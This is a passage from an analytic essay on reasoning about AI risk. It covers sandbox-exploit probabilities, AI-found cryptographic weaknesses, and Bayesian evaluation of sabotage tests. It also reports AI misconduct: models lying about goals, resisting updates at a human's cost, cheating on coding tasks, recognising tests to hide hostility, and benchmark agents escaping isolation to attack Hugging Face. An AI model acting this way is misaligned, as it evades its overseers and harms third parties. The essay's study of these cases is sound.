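4. Is the exploit enough for the harm alleged? Getting one message out of a sandbox is a long way from killing everyone.

(Whether the AI would want to use the exploit is a separate matter.)

Suppose someone thinks each of the four answers has a 0.8 probability of being yes, given that the earlier answers were all yes. The probability that all four are yes is then 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so this person should think the whole sequence is slightly less likely than not, even though they think each step is likely. The warning about Trump's six stages applies here too, because an AI that has already found an unforeseen exploit is probably more capable than we assumed at the start.

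The 0.41 is for one particular target. If any of 20 independent targets would do, and the AI has only a 0.1 chance against each, the probability that at least one falls is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88. The table shows how much the number of targets matters:

| Situation | Probability that the AI succeeds |
|---|---|
| One target, four steps at 0.8 each | 0.41 |
| Any of 20 independent targets, 0.1 each | 0.88 |
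| Any of 20 independent targets, 0.05 each | 0.64 |
| Any of 5 independent targets, 0.1 each | 0.41 |
| Any of 20 targets with identical flaws, 0.1 | 0.10 |

In this example, defenders gain more by removing 15 of the 20 targets than by making each one twice as hard to attack. If all the targets run the same software, the probability of any success is only 0.10, but a success gives the AI all 20 at once.

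People can easily switch between these calculations without noticing. Some computer somewhere almost certainly has a flaw that a superintelligence could exploit, but it doesn't follow that a particular, carefully built sandbox almost certainly has one. Conversely, an engineer who shows that one sandbox is secure hasn't ruled out other targets, such as the people who read the AI's output.

### HAWK, a signature scheme that passed two rounds of review

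A digital signature lets a computer check that a message or website is authentic. In 2022 an international team published HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and later entered it in a NIST competition. *Nobody Should Be Buying Proprietary Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Algorithms*, an article by a security consultant, reports that attackers had completely broken ten of the 40 entries by February 2024.

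NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) lists HAWK among the nine schemes that passed two rounds of review and advanced to a third in May 2026. But NIST warned that researchers still needed a more complete understanding of HAWK's relatively novel security assumptions.

On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack on HAWK. Finding it took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The person supervising the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition the next day, according to the timeline in Saarinen's *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026). They had known about the attack since June, when Anthropic told them privately.

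The attack shows that the answer to the first two questions can be yes even after years of expert review. It is much weaker evidence for a yes to the fourth. Anthropic recovered keys only for HAWK-256, a small version that its designers published as a challenge. The expected number of operations needed to break it fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security vendor, reports from the discussion on NIST's mailing list that the number for the larger HAWK-512 fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸. A computer that performed a billion billion operations a second would still need about ten million years to break HAWK-512.

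HAWK's designers could have restored its security by doubling the size of its keys. But the scheme's main attraction was its efficiency, and with larger keys it could no longer compete. The weakness ended HAWK's chances of becoming a standard, though nobody could have used it to forge a full-strength signature, and no real system relied on HAWK.

The discovery may not have been far beyond human ability. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had already shown in *HAWK* that a certain kind of mathematical knowledge would halve the scheme's security, but they did not have that knowledge. Van Gent now thinks that only one modest step was missing. Léo Ducas, one of the scheme's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a human reached similar results later that week.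 Another researcher had used GPT-5.6 to draft a different, weaker attack eleven days before Anthropic's announcement.

The cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Claude had applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone else. Experts also recognised the result once they saw it, and one confirmed it on the mailing list within about five hours. HAWK is therefore good evidence that AI can find things that experts overlook, but it is not an example of an exploit that relies on principles unknown to experts, as an air conditioner would have in the 11th century.

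### What the same model could not break

Anthropic also asked Claude to attack AES, the standard cipher that has protected much of the world's data since 2001. Claude found a way to speed up an existing attack by 200 to 800 times, but the attack works only on a weakened version with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. The attacker would also first have to get 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted under the secret key, which would take over a trillion years at a trillion messages a second.

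The full cipher has held so far, and Green gives a reason to expect it to last longer than HAWK did. Designers of ciphers like AES can deliberately make them messy and hard to untangle. Public-key schemes, which include digital signatures, need a neat mathematical structure that is easy to use in one direction and hard to reverse. Too few people have studied these structures for us to be sure that no better attacks exist. A forecast about exploits should therefore depend on the kind of system, even when the attacker is the same.

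Anthropic also reports progress against weakened versions of two other ciphers and small improvements in attacks on three more algorithms. It does not disclose how many algorithms Claude found nothing on, so we can't calculate a success rate from the announcement.

Not every reported exploit is real. In June 2026 four other researchers published what looked like an even more serious attack on HAWK, but cautioned that they had not tested the assumptions behind it. Saarinen spent about 48 hours implementing it with AI help. It succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on a tiny version of the problem and in none of 51 trials on a version twice the size, and Saarinen traced the failures to one of those assumptions. Checking an exploit can also take longer than finding it. Claude found the improved attack on weakened AES in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

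### A hundred thousand software flaws

HAWK is a single case, but the evidence from ordinary software covers a huge number of targets. Security researchers catalogue publicly known software flaws as CVEs. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one tally for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November. Another tally had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people searching for flaws with AI.

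Programmers had missed many of these flaws in old code, but AI systems well short of superintelligence could find them. This makes it very hard to believe that a superintelligence with access to ordinary software would find nothing.

Attackers have used only a small share of the flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) cites evidence of real attacks for 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI tools, or 1.3%. The ratio for all flaws was 1.4%, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Hinton's *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (2026) reports that the number of published flaws rose by 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of flaws known to have been exploited rose by 37%.

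These figures are reassuring about the average flaw, but less so about a company with many flaws. If a company's software contains 200 known flaws, each with an independent 1.4% chance that attackers have used it somewhere, the probability that they have used at least one is about 94%. The number of exploited flaws is also rising. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

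The 1.4% figure also doesn't measure what share of flaws a superintelligence could use. Human criminals need only a few good exploits and have no reason to try the rest. Many flaws are in programs that few people use, or do too little damage to be worth the effort. The figure depends on which flaws attackers can reach, which would be useful to them and which they have tried, and a superintelligence could differ from today's criminals on all three.

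The same searches help defenders. Researchers at Cisco Talos, whose figures Hinton reports, expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through the old code. As Saarinen says, "AI can't find bugs that aren't there". A more capable AI will have fewer flaws to exploit if developers find and fix them before it arrives, although it may also recognise flaws that earlier systems missed.

### Limits that apply to any intelligence

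Tests of current models are more informative when the models succeed. If Claude can find a flaw, a superintelligence presumably could too, but Claude's failure to break AES is little evidence that a superintelligence would fail. A mathematical proof can be stronger evidence than a failed test, because it can show that no method works, however clever the person or machine searching.

Suppose someone picks one of a million numbers, and you have to find out which by asking yes-or-no questions. Nineteen questions have only 2¹⁹, or 524,288, possible sequences of answers, too few to tell a million numbers apart. No strategy can guarantee success in 19 questions, so you and a superintelligence would both need 20 to be certain of finding the number.

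However, the proof covers only what the answers reveal, so an AI could still get the number another way, such as by reading it over the person's shoulder.

Proofs can also rule out particular kinds of exploit. Suppose engineers prove that a program in the sandbox can never make a memory error, and have a computer check the proof. For exploits that rely on memory errors in that program, the answer to the first question is then no, and extra intelligence makes no difference.

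Such a proof applies only within a stated scope. It might hold only while the program does one thing at a time, or only for inputs up to a set size. It would not cover other kinds of error or a person who can be talked into copying a file.

### Weather and chess

Physics also limits prediction. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson argue in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that some systems are chaotic, meaning that small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather forecasts, for example, become worse than historical averages after about ten days. Better measurements help little. If errors doubled every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely would extend a forecast by only about 20 days.

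Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the human brain probably makes some important aspects of our behaviour unpredictable too, which might make us harder to manipulate. Commenters replied that controlling something doesn't require predicting it far in advance. A good pinball player keeps the ball where the next shot is manageable, and people who can't forecast the weather build houses that can withstand a range of conditions. Human manipulators also often succeed without a detailed model of their victim's brain.

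Chaos therefore limits some plans much more than others. Small errors could easily ruin a plan in which an AI sends one message and then waits a year for a precise chain of events, but they may hardly matter if the AI can watch what happens and keep adjusting. One commenter suggested that if an AI needs to keep intervening to control someone, a nature retreat might be enough to clear the person's mind. This is a reason to limit how often a sandboxed AI can communicate, as well as how much it can say.

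In chess, a large disadvantage can outweigh superior skill. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon won a match 5–1 against Komodo, an engine far stronger than any human, when Komodo started each game without one of its knights. An engineer who limits an AI's time, data and outside connections is trying to give humans a similar advantage.

But a handicap that stops one opponent from winning may not stop a better one. Versions of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, that were trained to play without a knight have since beaten grandmasters in fast games. Arbital suggests that a superhuman Go player might beat the best human despite a two-stone handicap, and that a sufficiently powerful AI might persuade people to release it from confinement even if it could communicate only through a restricted channel.

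No amount of training can make a chess engine win with only a king left, because under the rules a lone king can't give checkmate. This limit applies to every possible engine, whereas Smerdon's victory was evidence about one engine on one occasion. With most real safeguards, as with Smerdon's extra knight, we know only that they have worked so far.

### If proofs hold only for the model

A pessimist can correctly reply that a proof concerns a mathematical model of a system, while a superintelligence would attack the real system. Human codebreakers have already done this. The one-time pad is a cipher that is provably unbreakable if the key is truly random, at least as long as the message, secret and never reused. In the 1940s, Soviet agencies violated the last condition by using some of their pads twice, and American codebreakers read part of the traffic.

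Modern software has the same problem. According to the article on proprietary cryptography, researchers in 2026 found two bugs in a library that its makers had marketed as formally verified. Yudkowsky's bribed bystander is another example of this problem, because the proof that perfect play in tic-tac-toe leads to a draw assumes that neither player acts outside the game.

None of this makes a proof worthless. Suppose you give an AI a 0.3 chance of escaping through a memory error in its sandbox and an independent 0.2 chance of escaping in some other way. The overall probability of escape is

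1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44.

A proof that rules out memory errors lowers the probability that a superintelligence will find an exploit from 0.44 to 0.20. If there is a 10% chance that the proof does not match the real software, and so gives no protection, the probability is about 0.22. An optimist who treats the proof as a guarantee ignores this remaining risk, while a pessimist who dismisses the proof because it covers only a model of the software still uses 0.44.

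The reply is much more useful when it names the condition that might fail. If the reply is "The proof assumes that the chip behaves as its manual describes", engineers can test that assumption and ask the four questions about a fault in the chip. "The AI will step outside the model" doesn't identify anything to test, and it leaves open whether any exploit exists, whether the AI could find and reach it, and how much damage it could do.

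## Checking whether any observation could count against the claim

An AI that hides bad intentions looks a lot like one that has none, so a pessimist can dismiss every friendly AI as pretending. An optimist can likewise explain away any dangerous AI as the result of a bug that developers will soon fix. Either of them might be right, but if someone would be equally confident whatever AIs did, their confidence isn't evidence of how hard alignment is.

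### A plate of cookies

Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory like this. According to the theory, training gives AIs strange preferences that nobody intended, and AIs with them will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. The critics want to know what the theory implies about existing AIs, since they agree it would be unreasonable to demand a murderous superintelligence as proof. Millions of people use these AIs every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone.

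Yudkowsky and Soares explain why this doesn't reassure them in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another part of their book's online supplement. Developers trained the AIs until they said friendly things, so it is no surprise that they do. An AI can play a grizzled sea captain without becoming one. Many goals could lead an AI to act nicely in ordinary conversations, and Yudkowsky and Soares think most of them would end badly if a much more capable AI pursued them hard.

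Barnett and colleagues reply that you could say the same about anyone. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could be generous or could be plotting to poison everyone. Many goals could make someone share cookies, and you could even claim that most of them are not generous. But without specific evidence of a plot, the poisoning theory is implausible.

We are right to trust a coworker who brings cookies, because we already know a great deal about people, including that almost none of them poison their colleagues. The cookies themselves barely change the odds, since a poisoner would bring them too. The two sides disagree about the starting probability of harm from AI.

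The training argument also doesn't show that friendly behaviour is a sign of danger. If an office fires anyone who doesn't bring cookies, an employee's cookies are poor evidence of either generosity or poison. Yudkowsky and Soares have given a good reason not to be reassured by friendly behaviour, but they need separate evidence that something is wrong.

### Three meanings of "unfalsifiable"

A claim is logically unfalsifiable if no possible observation would contradict it, as with "the sky is green or it isn't". The claim that superintelligence will kill everyone is logically falsifiable, because it would be false if people built one and were all fine 50 years later.

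Other claims are hard to test in advance. S.K., who answered the Mechanize essay line by line on LessWrong, points out that no existing AI could take over the world or survive without people. Even a hostile AI would gain nothing by trying now, so the lack of attempts is weak evidence that AIs are friendly. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of Barnett and colleagues similarly argues that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until AIs are very capable.

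A claim is self-sealing if its holders read every possible observation as support or as irrelevant. This depends on the people as much as on the claim. Two pessimists could make the same prediction for the same reasons, but one might drop it after ten years of good news while the other never would.

The essay mostly shows that the theory is hard to test in advance, though it also suggests that the theory's holders may have made it self-sealing. The distinction matters because only making a theory self-sealing is a mistake in reasoning. Being hard to test doesn't make a theory less likely to be true, just as the lack of a telescope doesn't make an asteroid less likely to hit us.

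A good theory of a distant event usually implies something about the years before it. An astronomer who predicts an asteroid impact can also say where the asteroid will appear next month. Defenders of MIRI sometimes answer that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. Nobody can tell when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour.

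The atom is a fair example, but physicists know its half-life from observing enormous numbers of similar atoms, and nobody has observed a superintelligence. A pessimist who is sure of the endpoint therefore needs other support, most naturally from the behaviour of earlier AIs. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* takes the danger seriously and accepts the Mechanize demand for testable predictions about earlier systems. Disagreement among experts also makes its writer wary of assigning a high probability to doom.

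### Is the opposite view any easier to test?

MIRI had faced the same complaint before, and it led to a long argument on LessWrong. One participant argued that a theory can only be unfalsifiable relative to a rival. If we would observe the same things until it is too late, whether or not AI kills everyone, then the theory that it will and the theory that it won't are equally untestable, and you can't reject only one of them on that ground.

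Someone objected with the example of the Second Coming. If Jesus returns tomorrow, that refutes the theory that he never will, but a day without his return doesn't refute the theory that he will, since he might come later. The first participant answered that each such day still counts slightly against his return, because if he is going to return, there is some chance of it happening on any given day.

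Although the objection is correct about strict refutation, the answer is correct about probability, which is all we need for most purposes. We therefore only need to check whether any observation has a likelihood ratio other than 1.

A successful prediction counts only against rivals who expected something else. MIRI expected very powerful AI when many people thought it was far off or impossible, so the success of that prediction counts against those people. It doesn't count against Barnett and colleagues, because their company's stated long-term goal, as a commenter on their work noted, is to enable the automation of all valuable work in the economy.

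People often avoid the comparison by making their own view the default and putting the burden of proof on their opponents. Karl Popper illustrated falsifiability with the claim "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes but no number of white ones can prove. Someone could treat "humans can't build superintelligence by 2100" the same way and say that it stands until someone builds one. An opponent could just as well say that "humans can build it by 2100" stands until someone identifies the obstacle that will stop them.

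People often make the same move in arguments about alignment. An optimist may assume that AIs are friendly until someone catches one plotting, and a pessimist may assume that they are dangerous until someone proves otherwise. Like assigning the burden of proof, choosing a default assumption doesn't make either view more likely to be true.

### A cover-up explains everything, at a price

Philosophers have debated a very similar problem with conspiracy theories, where believers can explain any missing evidence by saying that the conspirators hid it. Brian Keeley pointed out in 1999 that this makes such theories unfalsifiable in a sense, but also that real conspirators do hide things. Anyone who strictly demanded falsifiability during Watergate might have given up before the evidence came out.

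A hostile AI that understood its situation would have a reason to hide its aims, so it is fair to say that the theory of hidden motives predicts a lack of evidence. Scientists also protect their theories from conflicting observations. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws implied, astronomers kept the laws, proposed an unseen planet, and found Neptune. The same approach later failed with Mercury, whose orbit led them to propose a planet called Vulcan that does not exist. Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained Mercury's orbit.

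Any theory can survive any observation if you add enough assumptions. But each assumption might be false, so adding it makes the whole story less probable. Suppose you start with a 20% probability that an AI is hostile, and nobody has ever caught it doing anything hostile. To explain this, you assume that the AI recognises every test (which you think has a 0.5 chance of being true of a hostile AI), that it never reveals its plans in its written reasoning (0.5) and that it behaves consistently across millions of conversations (0.2). A hostile AI that does all three has a starting probability of

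0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01.

Suppose also that people would have caught any other kind of hostile AI by now, and that a benign AI would certainly have a clean record. Given the clean record, the probability that this AI is hostile is then 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.8), or about 1.2%. The story explains the record perfectly, but the extra assumptions it needs make it improbable.

Now suppose you think each assumption has a 0.9 chance of being true, because an AI capable enough to worry about would naturally do all these things. The probability that it is hostile then falls only from 20% to about 15%. The same three assumptions can therefore lower that probability a lot or a little, depending on how likely they are. Critics who object that an assumption is convenient should argue about its probability, which researchers can often measure, for example by checking how well an AI distinguishes tests from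 ordinary use.

Other excuses come from outside the theory and work for almost any theory. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues found it hard to trust arguments from people whose business is to speed up AI. Another answered that MIRI's staff also earn their living from their view of the danger. Barnett replied that he had formed his main views on AI risk before he could profit much from them. People could repeat this exchange after any incident or clean test without learning anything about what AIs are like.

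Long lists of disaster scenarios raise a similar worry, since a pessimist can replace each refuted scenario with the next. Claims about aviation safety are falsifiable even though an aeroplane can crash in many ways, so a list is not a problem in itself. Suppose someone believes in five independent routes to disaster, each with a 10% chance, so the overall chance is about 41%. If evidence rules out one route, their estimate should fall to about 34%. If it stays at 41% as successive routes are ruled out, they are not letting evidence count against the claim.

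It is much easier to accuse people of letting no observation count against their claim than to show that they do. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that short, fact-based conversations with an AI reduced conspiracy believers' belief by about 20%, and that the effect lasted, even though critics have often described such people as immune to evidence. Failing to persuade Yudkowsky or Barnett in an online argument is therefore weak evidence that nothing could persuade them.

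### What a passed test is worth

Suppose a lab tests whether an AI will sabotage its work when nobody seems to be watching. A benign AI passes with probability 0.99, because it may occasionally do something by accident that looks like sabotage. A hostile AI passes with probability 0.95, because it usually recognises the test and behaves itself. If you thought beforehand that the AI was 50% likely to be hostile, a pass should lower this to

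0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.99) ≈ 0.49.

Suppose hostile AIs fail a test 5% of the time and benign ones fail it 1% of the time. If an AI is initially equally likely to be hostile or benign, a pass lowers the probability that it is hostile only to about 49%, while a failure raises it to about 83%. A pessimist who gives little weight to a pass and a lot of weight to a failure is therefore not necessarily being unfair.

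As with clean reviews, many passes add up to strong evidence only if they are independent. Suppose that 90% of hostile AIs recognise every test and always pass, while the other 10% never recognise one and pass half the time. Their average is still 0.95. Similarly, suppose that 98% of benign AIs always pass and 2% pass half the time, which gives an average of 0.99. This table shows the probability that the AI is hostile after a run of passes:

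| Passes in a row | Independent passes | Most hostile AIs recognise every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

Passing a hundred tests would be excellent evidence if the results were independent, but if the AI can recognise every test, a hundred passes are hardly better evidence than one. The millions of friendly conversations that Barnett and colleagues mention aren't independent either, because a few models with similar training produced nearly all of them.

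A perfect record can even be evidence of hostility. Suppose instead that benign AIs slip up at random in 1% of tests. Only about 37% of them would then pass all 100 tests, compared with 90% of the hostile ones, so a perfect record would raise the probability of hostility from 50% to 71%. This reasoning is sound as long as the person also accepts that, on these numbers, an AI that fails exactly one of the 100 tests is almost certainly benign, because a hostile one would either pass them all or fail about 50.

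Nobody knows how often hostile AIs would pass the test, but researchers can estimate the rate by deliberately training an AI to sabotage its work and then testing it. If only 30% of such AIs pass, a single pass lowers the probability of hostility from 50% to 23%. An AI that became hostile by itself might hide better than one trained to be hostile, so the estimate would need a margin for that. It would still be much better than having each side assume a number that suits its argument.

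### If good news can't count, bad news can't either

Before the sabotage test, the AI has a 97% chance of passing, which would leave you at 0.49, and a 3% chance of failing, which would take you to 0.83. The average of these, weighted by their chances, is

0.97 × 0.49 + 0.03 × 0.83 ≈ 0.50,

which is where you started. This is true of any observation, and people call it conservation of expected evidence. If you could predict that a test would make you more worried on average, you should be more worried already.

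It follows that if a pass leaves you at exactly 50%, a failure must leave you there too. A pass is uninformative only if hostile and benign AIs are equally likely to pass, and then they are also equally likely to fail. A pass can be weak evidence that an AI is benign while a failure is strong evidence that it is hostile, provided that failures are rare.

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* argues that today's language models need not work like the AIs that people worry about, even though we call both "AI". Someone who accepts this can reasonably dismiss millions of friendly conversations with language models as evidence about superintelligence, but they must also dismiss cases where a model resorts to blackmail.

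Yudkowsky and Soares narrowly avoid this problem. In the same part of If Anyone Builds It, they warn that lessons from current models may not transfer to superintelligence, but also list six kinds of misbehaviour as early evidence for their theory. This is consistent if friendly behaviour counts as weak evidence against the theory. They call language models "noisy sources of evidence", which allows for this, but they never say how much friendly behaviour would lower their estimate.

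The same rule applies to optimists. *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* describes current AIs as really nice and somewhat naive, and discounts the known cases of dishonesty because the scenarios made it fairly clear that the AI should lie. That may be a good objection to those tests, but anyone who dismisses lying in an artificial scenario can't then count honesty in a similar scenario as evidence in an AI's favor. One commenter on Barnett and colleagues complained that critics ask for experiments and then dismiss the results as toy examples.

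The rule also applies to anyone who has become more pessimistic over the years. If events made MIRI more confident, other events would have made it less confident, and it should be able to say which. A participant in the LessWrong argument replied that people can also learn by thinking, as when a mathematician proves a theorem overnight without observing anything new. That is true, but someone who became more pessimistic this way should present a better argument rather than describe recent events as confirmation.

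### What each side said in 2025

Both sides put their views in writing in 2025, and these are the parts that concern existing or near-future AIs:

| | If Anyone Builds It | Barnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | AIs mostly act helpfully | AIs mostly act helpfully |
| Unusual situations | Strange drives show through | Failures are rare and resemble human ones |
| Further work by developers | AIs look more normal, but the strangeness keeps leaking out | Developers observe problems and patch them |

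We can learn little from ordinary use because both sides expect the same thing there. They differ more about unusual situations, which is where Yudkowsky and Soares say to look.

Their six kinds of misbehaviour come mostly from such situations. An early version of Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals and tried to write self-propagating malware. In an artificial scenario created by Anthropic, nine out of ten models were willing, or acted as if they were willing, to let a human die rather than accept an update. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tasks, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and an update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. Chatbots also fed some users' delusions, although the same models will say that doing so is harmful if you ask them.

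These cases support the theory less strongly than they seem to, because Yudkowsky and Soares had already seen them when they wrote that the theory predicts them. The cases also came disproportionately from Anthropic, which they attribute to other companies barely running such tests. The number of incidents therefore partly reflects how much testing is done. Both optimists and pessimists can quote Anthropic's report that extreme actions were rare and difficult to provoke in the final version of Claude Opus 4, though still more common than in earlier models.

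Barnett and colleagues answer that every item on the list is distinctly human, because Hitler, flatterers and cheats are all human. S.K. replies that no ordinary person would start calling themselves MechaHitler because of a badly worded instruction, and adds a stranger example, GPT-4o's obsession with spirals. I don't think any incident could settle this, because "alien" and "human-like" are too vague. Almost anything an AI does will resemble something humans have done and also look odd in some way.

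AI systems were exploiting their rewards before this dispute began. A commenter responding to Barnett and colleagues cites a 1998 experiment in which researchers trained a simulated cyclist to ride towards a goal. They rewarded it for moving closer but did not penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius and kept collecting the reward. The commenter concludes that Yudkowsky and MIRI deserve no special credit for predicting that AIs would exploit their rewards. This is a fair point about their record as forecasters, but it does not make the theory less likely to be true, since a theory can be right about something that other people noticed first.

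The table's last row shows how each view could come to fit any observation. S.K. quotes Yudkowsky as saying that companies have a decent chance of getting a handle on AI-induced psychosis with patches that "push the weirdness further from view". On that account, the weirdness is there whether the patches fail and expose it or work and hide it. An optimist can likewise treat a failure as a problem developers are about to fix, and the absence of failures as proof that they have fixed it.

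### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) reports that she and her fellow investigators found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found an illicit way to communicate. The agents formed large teams to cheat, and 700 of them worked together on the attack.

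People soon disagreed about what this meant. Before the investigators published their report, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said in Stokel-Walker (2026), *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had "not gone rogue", because it did what someone had asked, by cheating. In October, after the report came out, Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, still argued that OpenAI had failed to restrict the agents properly and that the panic was overblown.

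These explanations are compatible with the agents having drives their developers didn't intend, because a poorly restricted agent can only misbehave if it does something its developers wanted to prevent. The attack doesn't refute Barnett and colleagues either. They had named reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success, as one of the most plausible future risks, and the attack was an extreme case of it.

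Their claim that harmful behaviour is rare is harder to assess, because nobody had said in advance what to measure it against. Of the 1,200 agents, 58% joined the attack, which is not rare, but those cases are a tiny share of all the conversations people had with AIs that month.

Even so, the attack does count against the strongest version of the claim that alignment happens by default. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* says that as developers apply more training pressure, models just get better at following developers' intent. If so, it is surprising that hundreds of agents from a leading lab would cooperate to attack another company. The high rates of cheating and false reports of success on impossible coding tasks, which Bowkis and colleagues cite, also count against this view.

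The attack also counts somewhat against the idea that current AIs all patiently hide their aims until they can take over, because these agents took a large risk of discovery to do better on a benchmark. Yudkowsky and Soares don't need that idea, since strange drives could make an AI reckless as easily as patient. But the attack makes it harder to explain away a lack of observed misbehavior as concealment. AIs that expose themselves over a benchmark are less likely to be hiding something larger without a slip, though more capable AIs might be better at hiding it.

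If an attack like this had a 20% chance of happening in 2026 if alignment is hard and a 5% chance if it is easy, the likelihood ratio is 4, and seeing the attack would raise someone's belief that alignment is hard from 50% to 80%. With chances of 20% and 15%, that belief would rise only to 57%. People who pick these numbers after the event can get almost any answer, which is the main reason to write them down earlier. Hindsight is a particular danger here because the scale of the attack surprised even Cotra, who calls it a major warning shot. She had at first assumed that a few agents had escaped separately or that one agent had created several others.

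According to Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo did commit to predictions for 2027 at the end of their November debate. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AIs that can beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. By the end of 2027 we should know who was closer. But these predictions are all about what AIs will be able to do, and an AI with any of these abilities could be friendly or hostile.

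## Writing a conditional that evidence can change

Erdil and Kokotajlo's predictions for 2027 will show who was right about laundry robots, but neither man said what the answer would imply about alignment. Arguments that assume expert failure often have the same gap. To close it, an author has to write down things that speakers usually leave out. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, 76% of the conclusions depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated, and speakers left about a third of their claims about cause and effect unstated. (Language models inferred the missing premises, so these figures are rough.)

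### Five steps and an example

1. Name the plan, the reviewers, their time and tools, and the kind of flaw you are worried about.
2. State the miss rate for flaws of that kind and where the figure comes from. If it is a guess, say so.
3. State the probability that the plan has such a flaw, and the probability of disaster if the reviewers miss it and developers go ahead.
4. Multiply the three numbers and report the total beside the conditional.
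5. Before looking at any new results, write down which ones would raise or lower each number, and by how much.

Take the sentence "The reviewers will miss something." Reviewers nearly always miss something, if only a typo, so no review could ever show that the sentence is false. Here is a version that evidence can change, with invented numbers:

> A lab plans to train its next model to do alignment research. Four members of its safety team will first review the plan for three weeks, with access to the code and two AI reviewers. There is a 40% chance that the plan has a flaw that would make the model pursue goals its developers did not intend. If it does, there is a 50% chance that the whole team misses it, because the team missed 12 of 24 such flaws that colleagues planted in earlier plans. If the team misses it and the lab goes ahead, there is a 10% chance of an irreversible catastrophe,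 since later safeguards would probably stop the model. The chance of a catastrophe from such a flaw is therefore 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 2%.

Someone who thinks 2% is far too low can now say which of the three numbers is wrong. They might also point out that 24 flaws make a small test, so the result is compatible with a miss rate anywhere from about 29% to 71%, which would put the total between 1.2% and 2.8%. The 2% applies before the review. If the team reports no serious flaw, the figure rises to 2.5%, assuming the team always passes sound plans.

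For the fifth step, the author could add a table like this:

| Number | Now | What would raise it | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan has such a flaw | 40% | Outside auditors find serious flaws in most of the lab's last ten plans | The auditors find none |
| The team misses it | 50% | The team misses 9 of 12 newly planted flaws | The team misses 3 of 12 |
| Catastrophe follows | 10% | A weaker model, trained to misbehave, gets past the later safeguards | The safeguards stop it in every trial |

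The author should also say how far each number would move, since otherwise a change from 50% to 49.9% would keep the promise. This is easiest for the miss rate, because the author can pool the old and new tests. Three misses in 12 new tests would bring the total to 15 out of 36, or 42%, and nine would bring it to 21 out of 36, or 58%.

Optimists can use the same form. The claim "Developers will fix any problem in time" needs to specify a kind of problem, a deadline, and the share of similar problems that developers have fixed before such a deadline. A claim about an exploit would specify the system, the AI's access to it and the alleged damage, and would replace the miss rate with the probability that the AI finds the exploit and can reach it.

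### Planting flaws in the lab's own plans

Published miss rates vary so much that a lab would do better to measure its own reviewers' rate. The most direct way is to plant flaws in plans like the one under review and count how many the reviewers miss.

Suppose they miss none out of 100. Their true miss rate might still be above zero, because they might have been lucky. If it were 3%, the chance of catching all 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%, so we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3%. With no misses in *n* trials, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is above 30, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, who can mistake a short run of operations without a disaster for proof that the operation is safe. A surgeon with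 no disasters in 40 operations can rule out only a risk above about 7.5%.

The rule assumes independent trials. If one colleague plants all 100 flaws with the same kind of change, the reviewers may catch one and then look for that change everywhere. They may also read more carefully if they know about the test. A lab could avoid this by planting flaws in ordinary reviews without warning, as long as someone removes them before anyone uses the plan.

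A more serious problem is that people can plant only flaws they already understand. Suppose the reviewers miss 3% of familiar flaws, but a fifth of all serious flaws are of a new kind, of which they miss 90%. Their overall miss rate is then

0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.204.

Almost all of this comes from the new kind, which the test didn't measure. The lab can get some idea of the problem by asking outsiders to invent flaws unlike any in earlier tests. If the miss rate rises from 3% to 40% on flaws that are new to the reviewers, it will probably be at least as high on flaws that are new to everyone.

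### Comparing what two reviewers find

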